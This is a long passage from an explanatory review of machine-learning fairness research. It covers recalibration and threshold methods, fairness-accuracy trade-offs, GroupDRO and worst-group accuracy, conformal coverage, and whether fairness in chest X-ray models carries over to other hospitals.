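Loss of calibration is especially serious when doctors use a fixed risk threshold to decide whom to treat. US guidelines recommend considering statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and more intensive treatment above 20%. Researchers used data on 25,619 people from six US heart studies to compare ways of adjusting a risk model for four groups, Black and non-Black women and men.

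One approach recalibrated the scores separately in each group, and another added a penalty for unequal error rates at the two treatment thresholds. With the penalty, the standard deviation of false positive rates across groups at the 7.5% threshold fell from 9.4 points to 5.4. Performance as measured by AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.822.

The scores no longer meant what doctors would take them to mean:

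| Score shown to the doctor | Actual risk, original model | Actual risk, with the equalised-odds penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 43.6% |

The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 54%, but even the lower end is far above 20%. Some patients at very high risk would have missed the more intensive treatment.

After recalibration, people with a score of 7.5% had an actual risk of 7.6%, but recalibration also increased the spread of false negative rates between groups from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. At a score of 20%, it made calibration less equal between groups, possibly because few people had such high scores. Recalibration is not always an improvement either, but where a guideline fixes the threshold, accurate risk estimates in each group are the better aim.

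### One method in eight settings

More recently, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested thresholds instead of penalties. It applied Fairlearn's threshold method to eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the eight used the same law-school data. Each setting had two or three types of model, for a total of 21 pairs of model and setting.

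Enforcing demographic parity narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 pairs where it was originally above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was below 5 points. Narla sensibly suggests checking the size of the gap before intervening, but the evidence for the 5-point cut-off comes from only two lending datasets.

Most of the failures at large gaps were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these groups determined the largest gap. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the method narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 pairs. The remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on.

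The loan results show that a fairness ratio can be misleading. One model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After it was trained to close the gap, the ratio was 0.97, close to perfect parity, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%. The actual default rate was 20%. A lender who refused everyone the model flagged would have achieved parity by turning away many more people, rich and poor.

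The constraint may not have caused all of this. The original models used the default threshold, whereas the threshold method also switched to maximising balanced accuracy, which gives much more weight to rare outcomes. Narla did not test that switch without the fairness constraint, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the reported accuracy loss came from closing the gap. On the law-school data, three models cut the gap by 96% to 97%, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15.

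### Where equality cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a much more encouraging conclusion after studying four programmes with limited places: mental-health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, support for pupils likely to drop out in El Salvador, and help for US school projects likely to miss their funding targets. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data.

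In each case they chose group-specific thresholds that equalised true positive rates while keeping the number of places fixed, then tested them on later data. Without the adjustment, the jail programme's models typically identified a 40% to 100% larger share of at-risk white people than of at-risk Black people. The adjustment made the shares nearly equal. Across all four programmes, it changed the positive predictive value by no more than 1 percentage point.

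The loss is small, though it could still mean 100 fewer correctly chosen pupils among the 10,000 in the El Salvador programme. The differences were not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove they were zero.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that limited places help to explain the result, and the screening example supports this. If the hospital can examine only 300 people, any 300 of the 650 with a score of 0.80 will include about 240 who are sick. Choosing at random from the 650 would catch about 37% of the sick in A and 28% in B. Giving 214 places to A and 86 to B would catch 34% in both, and the total would still be 240. With up to 525 places, the hospital can equalize the two rates without catching fewer sick people overall. Beyond that, it runs out of people in B with scores of 0.80 and has to flag some with scores of 0.20 to keep the rates equal.

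Under this rule, about 13 sick people in A lose their places and about 13 in B gain them. This isn't levelling down, because the losses in A make the gains in B possible. But the people who lose their places are still worse off, and the unchanged overall result doesn't show this.

Cruz and Hardt tested whether more elaborate methods achieve equality with less loss of accuracy than thresholds do. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys. Earlier comparisons were often unfair because the methods started from models of different quality and tolerated different gaps between groups. Cruz and Hardt therefore took each fairness-trained model and chose new thresholds for maximum accuracy, a step they call *unprocessing*, to see how good its underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and applied group-specific thresholds at every level of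 tolerance. In every test, this model matched or beat all the others, within statistical uncertainty.

This shows that on tabular data of this kind, developers gain little from complicated training methods once they have a good model. It doesn't show that groups can be made equal without losing anything. Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and in some known theoretical cases it is not the best approach. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

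### Why the cost varies so much

The studies measured different kinds of performance loss. Thresholds don't alter the scores, so they can't reduce AUROC or calibration in any group, and any loss appears in the decisions. Penalties do change the scores, and Pfohl and colleagues looked for losses there. Rodolfa and colleagues measured the share of correct choices on a list of fixed length, while the hospital in the example can flag as many people as it likes. A claim that fairness reduces performance by 1% or 10% means little without the metric, the threshold and the number of places on the list.

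The loss also depends on the starting model, because a model below the Pareto front can become both fairer and more accurate. Some of the fairness methods that Cruz and Hardt tested were more accurate than ordinary training, but one of them took about ten times as long to train, so the higher accuracy may be due to the extra computation. Developers should compare a fairness method with the best ordinary model they could have built with the same effort.

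Biased labels can make an improvement look like a loss. When the hospital raises B's true positive rate to 80%, it flags another 200 people, of whom the records list 40 as sick and 160 as healthy, so measured accuracy falls by 6 points. Suppose 100 of those 160 have the disease but are undiagnosed. Then 140 of the new flags are correct and 60 are wrong, and true accuracy rises by 4 points. To find this out, the hospital would have to examine some of the people listed as healthy. Cruz and Hardt also mention research by Wei and colleagues in which fairness constraints helped the model learn about rare groups, which improved overall performance when labels contained errors.

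### Is there a price that no method can avoid?

*No-Free-Fairness* argues that some trade-off between fairness and performance is inherent in learning. Under its first theorem, if the average loss from a model's decisions must be the same in one group as for everyone else, the overall loss can't be lower than the lowest loss achievable in the harder group.

In the screening example, the lowest possible error rate with these scores is 20% in A and 11% in B. If the error rates must be equal, the overall rate is at least 20%, and the hospital can reach 20% only by making 90 more errors in B. The theorem follows almost directly from the fact that an overall rate is an average of group rates. It is a good argument against demanding equal error rates when one group's cases are harder, but it gives no reason to stop improving the model for that group.

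The theorem doesn't justify the paper's summary that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair". If the lowest possible error rate is 20% in both groups, the best model also has equal error rates. The theorem also doesn't apply to missed cases alone, because a hospital can reduce those to zero in every group by flagging everyone.

The second theorem concerns learning from limited data, even when a perfect rule exists. For any learning method, there is some population in which the expected ratio between the two costs is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1 means equality, so this bound doesn't rule equality out. The proof uses a population with at least twice as many kinds of people as training cases, and outcomes assigned by coin toss, so the model can only guess about most kinds. The paper also warns that strict fairness may require exponentially more data. But error in the proof's population is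 high with or without a fairness requirement, so the proof doesn't show that fairness is what makes learning difficult.

The third theorem gives the same result as the first, but for a limited type of model. It is the most useful to a developer because some of the error in the harder group may come from a model that is too simple or lacks a relevant feature. If a new blood test reduced the lowest possible error rate in group A from 20% to 11%, the hospital could have equal error rates without any additional mistakes in group B.

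## Does training for the worst-off group improve fairness and robustness together?

The methods in the last section aim for equality between groups. Another aim is to make the result for the worst-served group as good as possible. Researchers propose this both to make models fairer and to protect them against distribution shift.

The case for robustness is that a model that does well on its worst group does at least as well on any mix of groups, provided each group's patients resemble those in the training data. Suppose the hospital doesn't know what mix of groups A and B it will meet in a new district. The screening model's overall error rate is a weighted average of 20% in A and 11% in B, so it can't exceed 20%, and it reaches 20% only if every patient belongs to A.

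The argument for calling the same rule fair is that it puts the worst-off first. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, identify the rule with the Rawlsian solution in bargaining theory, which picks the outcome that is best for whoever fares worst.

### How GroupDRO works

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted this idea to large neural networks. The method is called *GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. It differs from ordinary training and from resampling in what it minimises:

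- Ordinary training: the sum over groups of (group's share of the data × group's average loss)
- Resampling: the sum over groups of (1/number of groups × group's average loss)
- GroupDRO: the largest of the groups' average losses

In ordinary training a small group hardly counts. Resampling draws cases from every group equally often, but the weights stay fixed even if one group is much harder to learn. GroupDRO changes the weights as training proceeds. Every group starts with the same weight, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

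1. Pick a group at random and draw a case from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss on this case), where η is a small number that sets the speed.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. If those losses stayed constant, the weights would move from 50% each to 80% and 20% after 20 turns for each group. The weights would start to move back if the second group's loss became larger than the first's. Training requires each person's group label, but using the finished model doesn't.

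### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa and colleagues also built the standard test for such methods, the bird dataset mentioned earlier. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the test data, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

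These are their results for Waterbirds and two other datasets, after tuning each method:

| Task | Average accuracy: ordinary, resampling, GroupDRO | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary, resampling, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0%, 95.1%, 93.5% | 63.7%, 88.0%, 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair in celebrity faces | 94.9%, 92.9%, 92.9% | 47.8%, 83.3%, 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.8%, 81.2%, 81.4% | 66.4%, 64.8%, 77.7% |

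GroupDRO raised accuracy for the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. These gains depended on keeping the network from fitting the training data too closely. A large network can fit every training case perfectly, which brings even the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves GroupDRO almost nothing to reduce. With standard settings, GroupDRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group of faces. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, GroupDRO reached 88.3%.

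Later work suggests that the adaptive weights matter less than the table implies. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing the groups or classes did about as well as the specialised methods of the time. Group labels were more useful for choosing between finished models than for training them. In a newer comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), GroupDRO's gains for minority groups came with lower confidence and sometimes lower accuracy for majority groups.

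The argument about mixes also assumes that the distribution of data within each group stays the same. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) question this assumption for small groups, because a few dozen images may not represent all the waterbirds on land that a model will have to classify. They extend GroupDRO to allow for changes within each group.

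### Raising the minimum and closing the gap

Suppose one model is 70% accurate for group A and 90% for group B, and a second is 68% accurate for A and 69% for B. The second model has a much smaller accuracy gap, 1 point instead of 20, but it is less accurate for both groups, so choosing it to reduce the gap would be levelling down. Choosing the first model for its higher worst-group accuracy would mean accepting a large inequality.

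A high minimum accuracy across groups also keeps the gap between them small. If a model is at least 91% accurate on every group, its accuracy on any two groups can differ by at most 9 points. If one group's cases are so hard that no model exceeds 70% on them, the gap can be as large as 30 points even when the minimum is as high as possible.

How far the gap closes also depends on how the groups are defined. If the hospital uses A and B, the group with the lowest accuracy is A, at 80%, which is the highest these scores allow. The aim is therefore already met, even though the model misses 40% of the sick people in B. Researchers usually define groups by both attribute and label, as in Waterbirds. That would give the hospital four groups, and the lowest accuracy would be 60%, for the sick people in B.

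By changing B's threshold, the hospital can reach a worst-group accuracy of at most about 78%. To do so, it also flags a random 72.5% of the people in B who score 0.20. The gap in true positive rates then shrinks from 20 points to 2, and the gap in false positive rates from 16 points to 2. Nobody in A is worse off. But the hospital catches only 36 more sick people in B while raising 145 more false alarms, and the positive predictive value in B falls from 80% to 47%.

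A different measure of benefit can lead to the opposite result. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows that a rule maximising the smallest number of true positives in any group agrees with equal opportunity only when base rates are equal. If the hospital has 300 places, the rule gives 150 to each group and finds 120 sick people in each. That is 24% of the sick in A and 60% in B, whereas equal opportunity would find 34% in both.

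Experimental results are also mixed. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), training for the worst group did well on six fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalised odds. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that improving worst-case performance doesn't guarantee smaller differences between groups, though some studies have found both. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compared error rates on comments that mention an identity group with those on other comments. GroupDRO narrowed the gap for four groups (black, Muslim, Christian, and gay or lesbian people) and widened it slightly for three (white people, women and men).

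"Worst-off" can be defined in more than one way. Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age, which is far more informative for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best model gave non-white workers 82% of the possible improvement over predicting the average income, but gave white workers worse predictions than the average would have. Han and colleagues prefer to maximise the smallest share of the possible improvement that any group receives, which gave both groups 57%.

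### The groups used in training

A model that does badly on women can be trained with men and women as the groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of grouping in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, using handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments. They arranged the training data so that a shortcut predicted the label more reliably in one group than in the other. In the X-rays, for example, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the groups were the two sexes. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training cases for one group and 80% for the other, but in only 50% of test cases for both.

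They trained 306 models, using several methods and many ways of dividing the data. This table shows accuracy for the two groups of people, averaged over the four datasets and over GroupDRO and resampling:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-served group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups of people | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
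| Groups of people × label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut × label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Groups of people × shortcut × label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training on the groups that showed the disparity didn't reduce it. The gap widened slightly, but the change was within the variation between training runs. Training on groups defined by the shortcut halved the gap, even though those groups weren't based on who the people were.

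Weighting can only change the mix of the groups it is given. No matter how the algorithm weights men and women, the shortcut still matches the label in 80% to 95% of cases, so the model keeps learning it. Weighting the four combinations of shortcut and label can reduce this to 50%, as in the test data. Alloula and colleagues found that performance closely tracked how well each grouping let the weighted training data match the test data.

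The group labels don't have to be perfect. Results began to worsen when more than 10% of the shortcut labels were wrong, but they were still better than with ordinary training. Identifying the shortcut is harder and requires the kind of error analysis described earlier. The study covers only disparities that come from shortcuts, and a group with too few training cases might well benefit from extra weight.

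### Current models for tabular data

Worst-group accuracy is still poor in the newest models for tables. A *tabular foundation model* learns from a large number of datasets in advance, then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, from October 2026, tested such models on five tasks, including income, credit-card default and bank marketing. It counts each combination of an attribute and a label as a group:

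| TabPFN, version 3 | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, original model | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| Five tasks, after GroupDRO | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Income within three US states, original model | 79.6% | 66.8% |
| Income within three US states, after GroupDRO | 79.2% | 71.1% |

The adaptation changed only 0.016% of the model's parameters. Adjusting the same parameters with the ordinary objective left worst-group accuracy on the five tasks at 47.3%, so the gain came from the objective rather than the extra training. The researchers had no group labels for training, so they used clusters of similar cases with the same label. This can reduce accuracy, as it did in Massachusetts, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9% and the mean fell by 3 points.

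### Does the worst group get reliable estimates of uncertainty?

A model that is more accurate for its worst group may still have confidence scores that don't match its accuracy. Surana measured this mismatch, called calibration error, for each group of comments. With ordinary training, it was 0.010 for comments that mention no identity group and between 0.039 and 0.144 for those that mention one. GroupDRO raised it to 0.118 for comments that mention no identity group, and the remaining differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. But calibration also became worse for seven of the eight identity groups, so this is levelling down. The groups had only 83 to 566 comments each, so real differences may remain.

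The damage matters when a model passes uncertain cases to a person. With ordinary training, the error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when Surana left out the 30% of comments the model was least confident about. After GroupDRO, leaving out more low-confidence comments raised the error rate.

*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. The evaluator takes cases with known labels and scores how badly each true label fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the label's predicted probability. The evaluator then sets a threshold at the value that 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is within the threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases whose set includes the true label, and it will be about 90% if new cases resemble the old ones.

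That guarantee applies to all cases combined. If 2.5% of cases belong to a group with 51% coverage, the rest need only 91% coverage for the total to reach 90%. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found nearly the same result on Waterbirds, where an ordinary model covered 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

They tested whether robust training fixes the problem or whether each group needs its own threshold. They combined five training methods with four image networks on Waterbirds and the celebrity faces. Since a bird's group depends on its unknown label, they checked each candidate label against the threshold for the group that label would put the image in. Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate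 thresholds. In the 51% case, separate thresholds alone raised coverage to 85%.

Robust training did help under a shared threshold. In the same case, retraining the last layer on balanced groups also reached 85%. Separate thresholds are more dependable, partly because each one is set to cover 90% of its own group. The training methods may also have been weaker than usual, because all five changed only the last layer. With one network, whose initial training was deliberately simple, GroupDRO scored 65% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91% in earlier work. But the pattern was the same when Octadion and colleagues retrained that whole network in three ways.

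Higher coverage came with larger prediction sets. The average set for waterbirds on land grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. There are only two labels, so at least 28% of those sets contained both and gave no information. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) describes randomised trials in which people used such sets to make decisions, and equal coverage led to unequal results. The researchers who ran the trials proposed sets of equal size instead. Robust training may help with this, as the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets in five of six comparisons, though some differences were tiny.

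### Are unfairness, shortcuts and shift the same problem?

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, argues that they can be, in a measurable sense. He defines the bias of a model as

I(prediction; attribute | true label)

This is the conditional mutual information, or how much the attribute reveals about the prediction once the true label is known. The attribute can be a person's sex, the background of a photograph or the hospital an image came from. Bias is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalised odds for that attribute. Mehta proves that if a model has nearly the same bias in two problems whose features overlap enough, its worst-group accuracy will be similar in both.

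This is partly right, because a shortcut is an imbalance between groups. If a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each are on their usual background, then waterbirds outnumber landbirds 19 to 1 in the pictures with water. A method that corrects imbalance can therefore correct a shortcut, which is why GroupDRO works on Waterbirds.

The theorem is too strong, though, because bias doesn't measure how hard the cases are. If a model is right about every clear photograph and guesses on blurred ones, and blur is equally common in every group, its bias is zero in any collection. But its accuracy in every group is 95% when 10% of the photographs are blurred and 70% when 60% are. The two collections still overlap by well over the minimum that Mehta suggests.

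His experiments don't settle the question either. For six pairs of datasets, the predicted differences in worst-group accuracy were within about half a point of the observed ones. For one of these pairs, the celebrity faces and an income task, the observed difference was 3.7 points. Yet the same paper reports worst-group accuracies of 47.2% and 71.2% for ordinary training on these two datasets, a difference of 24 points.

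The deeper difference is why a model's errors depend on an attribute. A bird's background has no stable connection with its species, so a model that ignores the background loses no accuracy once the backgrounds change. Differences between groups of people, however, can help predict the outcome. In the earlier example of a model that predicts everyone's risk exactly, no model with the same information could be more accurate in either group, so none could be more accurate on any mix of the two, and there is no robustness problem to fix. But the model's true positive rates of 80% and 31% violate equal opportunity, and equalizing them would mean more errors in at least one group.

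Enforcing fairness is an equally uncertain way to improve robustness. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which a fairness constraint leads to the best possible model for a new mix of groups. When those conditions don't hold, the constraint may leave performance on the new mix unchanged or even reduce it.

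## Does a model that is fair on its own data stay fair elsewhere?

Suppose a hospital has closed a model's fairness gap between groups A and B on its own patients, and a second hospital wants to use the model. Whether the gap stays closed depends on how the two hospitals differ and on which fairness metric is used to measure it.

If the second hospital differs only in its mix of groups, each group's rates stay the same, and so do the gaps between them. If base rates change but the sick and the healthy still resemble those at the first hospital, equal error rates stay equal, but selection rates and positive predictive values can diverge between groups because they depend on the base rates. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* by widening the difference between two groups' base rates. For models built to have equal error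 rates, the gap in selection rates grew from 1 point to 32, while the gap in error rates stayed between 3 and 5 points.

Hospitals also differ in their equipment, their records and how ill their patients are. Error rates that are equal at one hospital can therefore also be unequal at another, and the correction itself can cause the new gap. In the screening example, sick people in B have lower scores than sick people in A, so the hospital can raise B's true positive rate from 60% to 80%, the same as A's, by also flagging 80% of the people in B who score 0.20. If the second hospital keeps better records on group B, sick people in B might have the same scores as sick people in A. The corrected rule would then catch 96% of the sick people in B and 80% in A, while the uncorrected model would have caught 80% in both.

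### The chest X-ray experiment

The largest test of whether fairness carries over dates from June 2024. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. The number comes from combining:

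- four yes/no tasks: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, and "no finding" (nothing abnormal)
- four attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race together
- six training methods: ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, a method that averages the model's parameters over time, and two that try to remove group information from the model
- twelve settings for each method, with three random starts

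They measured fairness by comparing rates of missed illness between groups. They used the false negative rate for the three conditions and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means calling a sick person healthy. They compared adults under 40 with people over 80, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men.

Yang and colleagues tested how much a disease model's embeddings (the numbers into which it converts each X-ray) reveal about the patient. They froze the model and trained a simple regression to predict the patient's group from the embeddings. The models strongly encoded all four attributes, although nobody had trained them to recognise any.

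Models that encoded more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age on the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race when detecting fluid, and 0.59 for sex when detecting a collapsed lung. The gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups. We would expect this pattern if the models used demographic features as shortcuts, for example by treating signs of old age as evidence of heart disease. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a model can encode a patient's age without using it in the prediction. Significant gaps remained when they rebalanced the test data to make each disease equally common across age and race groups, so differences in prevalence don't fully explain the gaps.

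### Results on the original data

On the Boston data, the gaps were fairly easy to close. With ordinary training, the false negative rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some models trained with GroupDRO, or with a method that removes group information, had almost no gap and a similar AUROC.

On the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. The calibration theorem gives reason to expect this kind of conflict when base rates differ. The fairer models also had lower average precision, so a smaller share of their flags were correct on average across thresholds. A developer who looked only at AUROC and the gap in error rates would have missed both problems.

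### Performance carries over better than fairness

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC on the external data, in line with earlier findings on accuracy. Fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere:

| Correlation between original and external gap | Combinations |
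|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

For detecting fluid, the correlation between a model's fairness gap across age groups in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have tended to produce a larger gap elsewhere.

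Some of these results rest on limited data. Only the Californian collection records race, so every result about race concerns a single move between two places. Collapsed lungs are rare. At the average rate in the Boston data, only about 170 of the 5,027 test images of Black women would show one, so the false negative rate for this group is uncertain by several percentage points.

Few medical studies would detect a failure of this kind. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, a 2026 review of 78 studies, found that 27 tested their models on data from another centre and 11 compared groups of patients. None had tested a method for reducing gaps between groups in a prospective trial.

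### Splitting an external gap into its parts

A gap at the new hospital can be an old gap that came with the model or a new one. Let e be a group's error rate on the original data and e′ its error rate on the external data. Adding and subtracting the original rates gives

e′_B − e′_A = (e_B − e_A) + (e′_B − e_B) − (e′_A − e_A)

In words, the external gap equals the original gap plus the difference in how much the move hurts each group.

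Yang and colleagues apply this to a model moved in the other direction, from California to Boston, on the "no finding" task. In California, the model wrongly called sick women healthy 0.1 points less often than sick men, a negligible difference. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 points higher than in California for women and 0.8 points higher for men. These figures give a Boston gap of −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points. The published gap is 3.2 points, and rounding is just large enough to explain the discrepancy.

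Almost all of the gap in Boston was therefore new, so reducing the original gap would not have prevented it. The equation doesn't explain why the move was worse for women. It also needs labelled cases from both groups at the new hospital, so it can diagnose a gap but not predict one.

A gap can also shrink for a bad reason, if the move only makes the model worse for the better-served group.

### Choosing a model before seeing the new patients

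A developer usually has to choose a model using only the original data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. They considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model, since a model that had learned nothing would encode little about anyone. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen model's external fairness gap was than the smallest available.

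Choosing the model that encoded the least about the patient's group led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps on external data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on its original data. In a separate comparison of training methods, one of the two that remove group information did best.

The published p-value for the comparison of rules, below 10⁻⁹³, makes the result look more certain than it is. No rank test on two sets of 42 results can give such a small value. The test evidently compared 1,000 random resamples of the results, and drawing more would have made the value even smaller. The 42 settings also share the same five collections and Boston training data. The rule is promising for chest X-rays, but it needs testing with models trained at other hospitals.

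The study has other limits. The test on external data covered only chest X-rays, although Yang and colleagues repeated other parts of the study on photographs of skin and of the retina. The tasks were yes/no questions, although models trained on 14 findings at once gave similar results. The approach also treats demographic information as something a model should not use. The researchers acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong, since sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer. They suggest that in such cases a model should rely on the attribute only as much as its real effect justifies.

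### How much should a model know about the patient?

Parikh and colleagues argue that removing all demographic information is the wrong aim. A model that uses only signs of disease will still contain some information about a patient's group if the disease is more common in one group. If the model's internal numbers had the same distribution in both groups, it would have to flag the same share of each. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B had the disease, the two groups' error rates would then add up to at least 30 percentage points. For example, a model that flagged 35% of each group would miss the disease in at least 15% of group A and raise false alarms for at least 15% of group B.

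Their experiments compared this aim with a weaker one, which removes group information only among people with the same true outcome. They exaggerated the difference in base rates by deleting half of the positive cases in one group:

| Data and method | AUROC for predicting the group | AUROC for the task | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch tabular data, ordinary training | 0.77 | 0.90 | 5 points |
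| Dutch tabular data, remove all group information | 0.52 | 0.71 | 31 points |
| Dutch tabular data, remove it within each outcome | 0.68 | 0.89 | 3 points |
| X-rays (fluid in the lungs), ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.84 | 10 points |
| X-rays, remove all group information | 0.62 | 0.83 | 5 points |
| X-rays, remove it within each outcome | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2 points |

On the tabular data, removing all the information did serious damage. On the X-rays, it halved the gap with almost no loss of AUROC, though calibration became less equal between the sexes. The X-ray result is compatible with the rule of choosing the model that encodes least. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw benefits because their methods removed only some of the information. They recommend reducing it to the lowest level that still allows accurate predictions. This is sensible but hard to apply because nobody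 knows that level in advance.

Developers can also weaken shortcuts without knowing which group each patient belongs to. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped the training images to make a group's typical body shape harder to learn. For chest X-rays, this produced relative reductions in error-rate differences of about 5% between races, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, so most of each difference remained. The reductions were larger for a model that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain scans (53% for age and 31% for sex), but that dataset had only 272 patients.

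### Medical foundation models

A *foundation model* learns from a very large collection of images, and developers then adapt it to a particular task. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, November 2026) is the closest follow-up to the X-ray experiment on such models. It trained small classifiers on top of three of them and again found strong demographic encoding, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.90 for age, 0.68 to 0.78 for race and 0.89 to 1.00 for sex.

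They then erased the demographic information that a linear model can read. With BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, the rate at which patients were wrongly called healthy had been 16.7 points higher for those under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasing the information cut this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO, which specialises in X-rays, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. These figures are averages of three training runs.

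The results support the idea that age information contributes to the gap, but they don't support simply choosing the model that encodes age least strongly. RAD-DINO encoded age more strongly than BiomedCLIP but had a smaller gap before the erasure, though two models are too few to establish how encoding strength relates to the gap. Askari and Golnari also trained and tested on each dataset separately, so their study doesn't show whether the smaller gaps would persist at another hospital.

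Adapting a foundation model can change its fairness. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that further training on the task made all but one of the models less fair across age and sex groups. *FairGen* (2026), a method that generates synthetic medical images for training, was tested on three external collections. Its accuracy there was competitive, but it improved some fairness metrics while worsening others.

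### Bounds for populations nobody has tested

An auditor can calculate the largest gap that any sufficiently similar population could produce, without predicting what the next hospital will be like. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure similarity by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is based on how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other. This calculation allows for patients unlike any in the original data, whereas the earlier worst-case calculation only changed how common each type of patient was.

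In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most a distance δ, so the model's prediction can change only for people within δ of its decision boundary. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 75% in group B. Of the sick people in A, 4% are unflagged but within δ of the boundary. Of the sick people in B, 6% are flagged but within δ of it. In the worst case, A's rate rises to 84% and B's falls to 69%, so the gap grows from 5 to 15 percentage points.

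The calculation assumes that each group's size and base rate stay the same. This matters little for a bound on error rates, which don't depend on either. But a bound on the gap in selection rates could fail, because a new base rate changes how many people the model flags. The auditor must also choose δ without knowing how different the next population will be.

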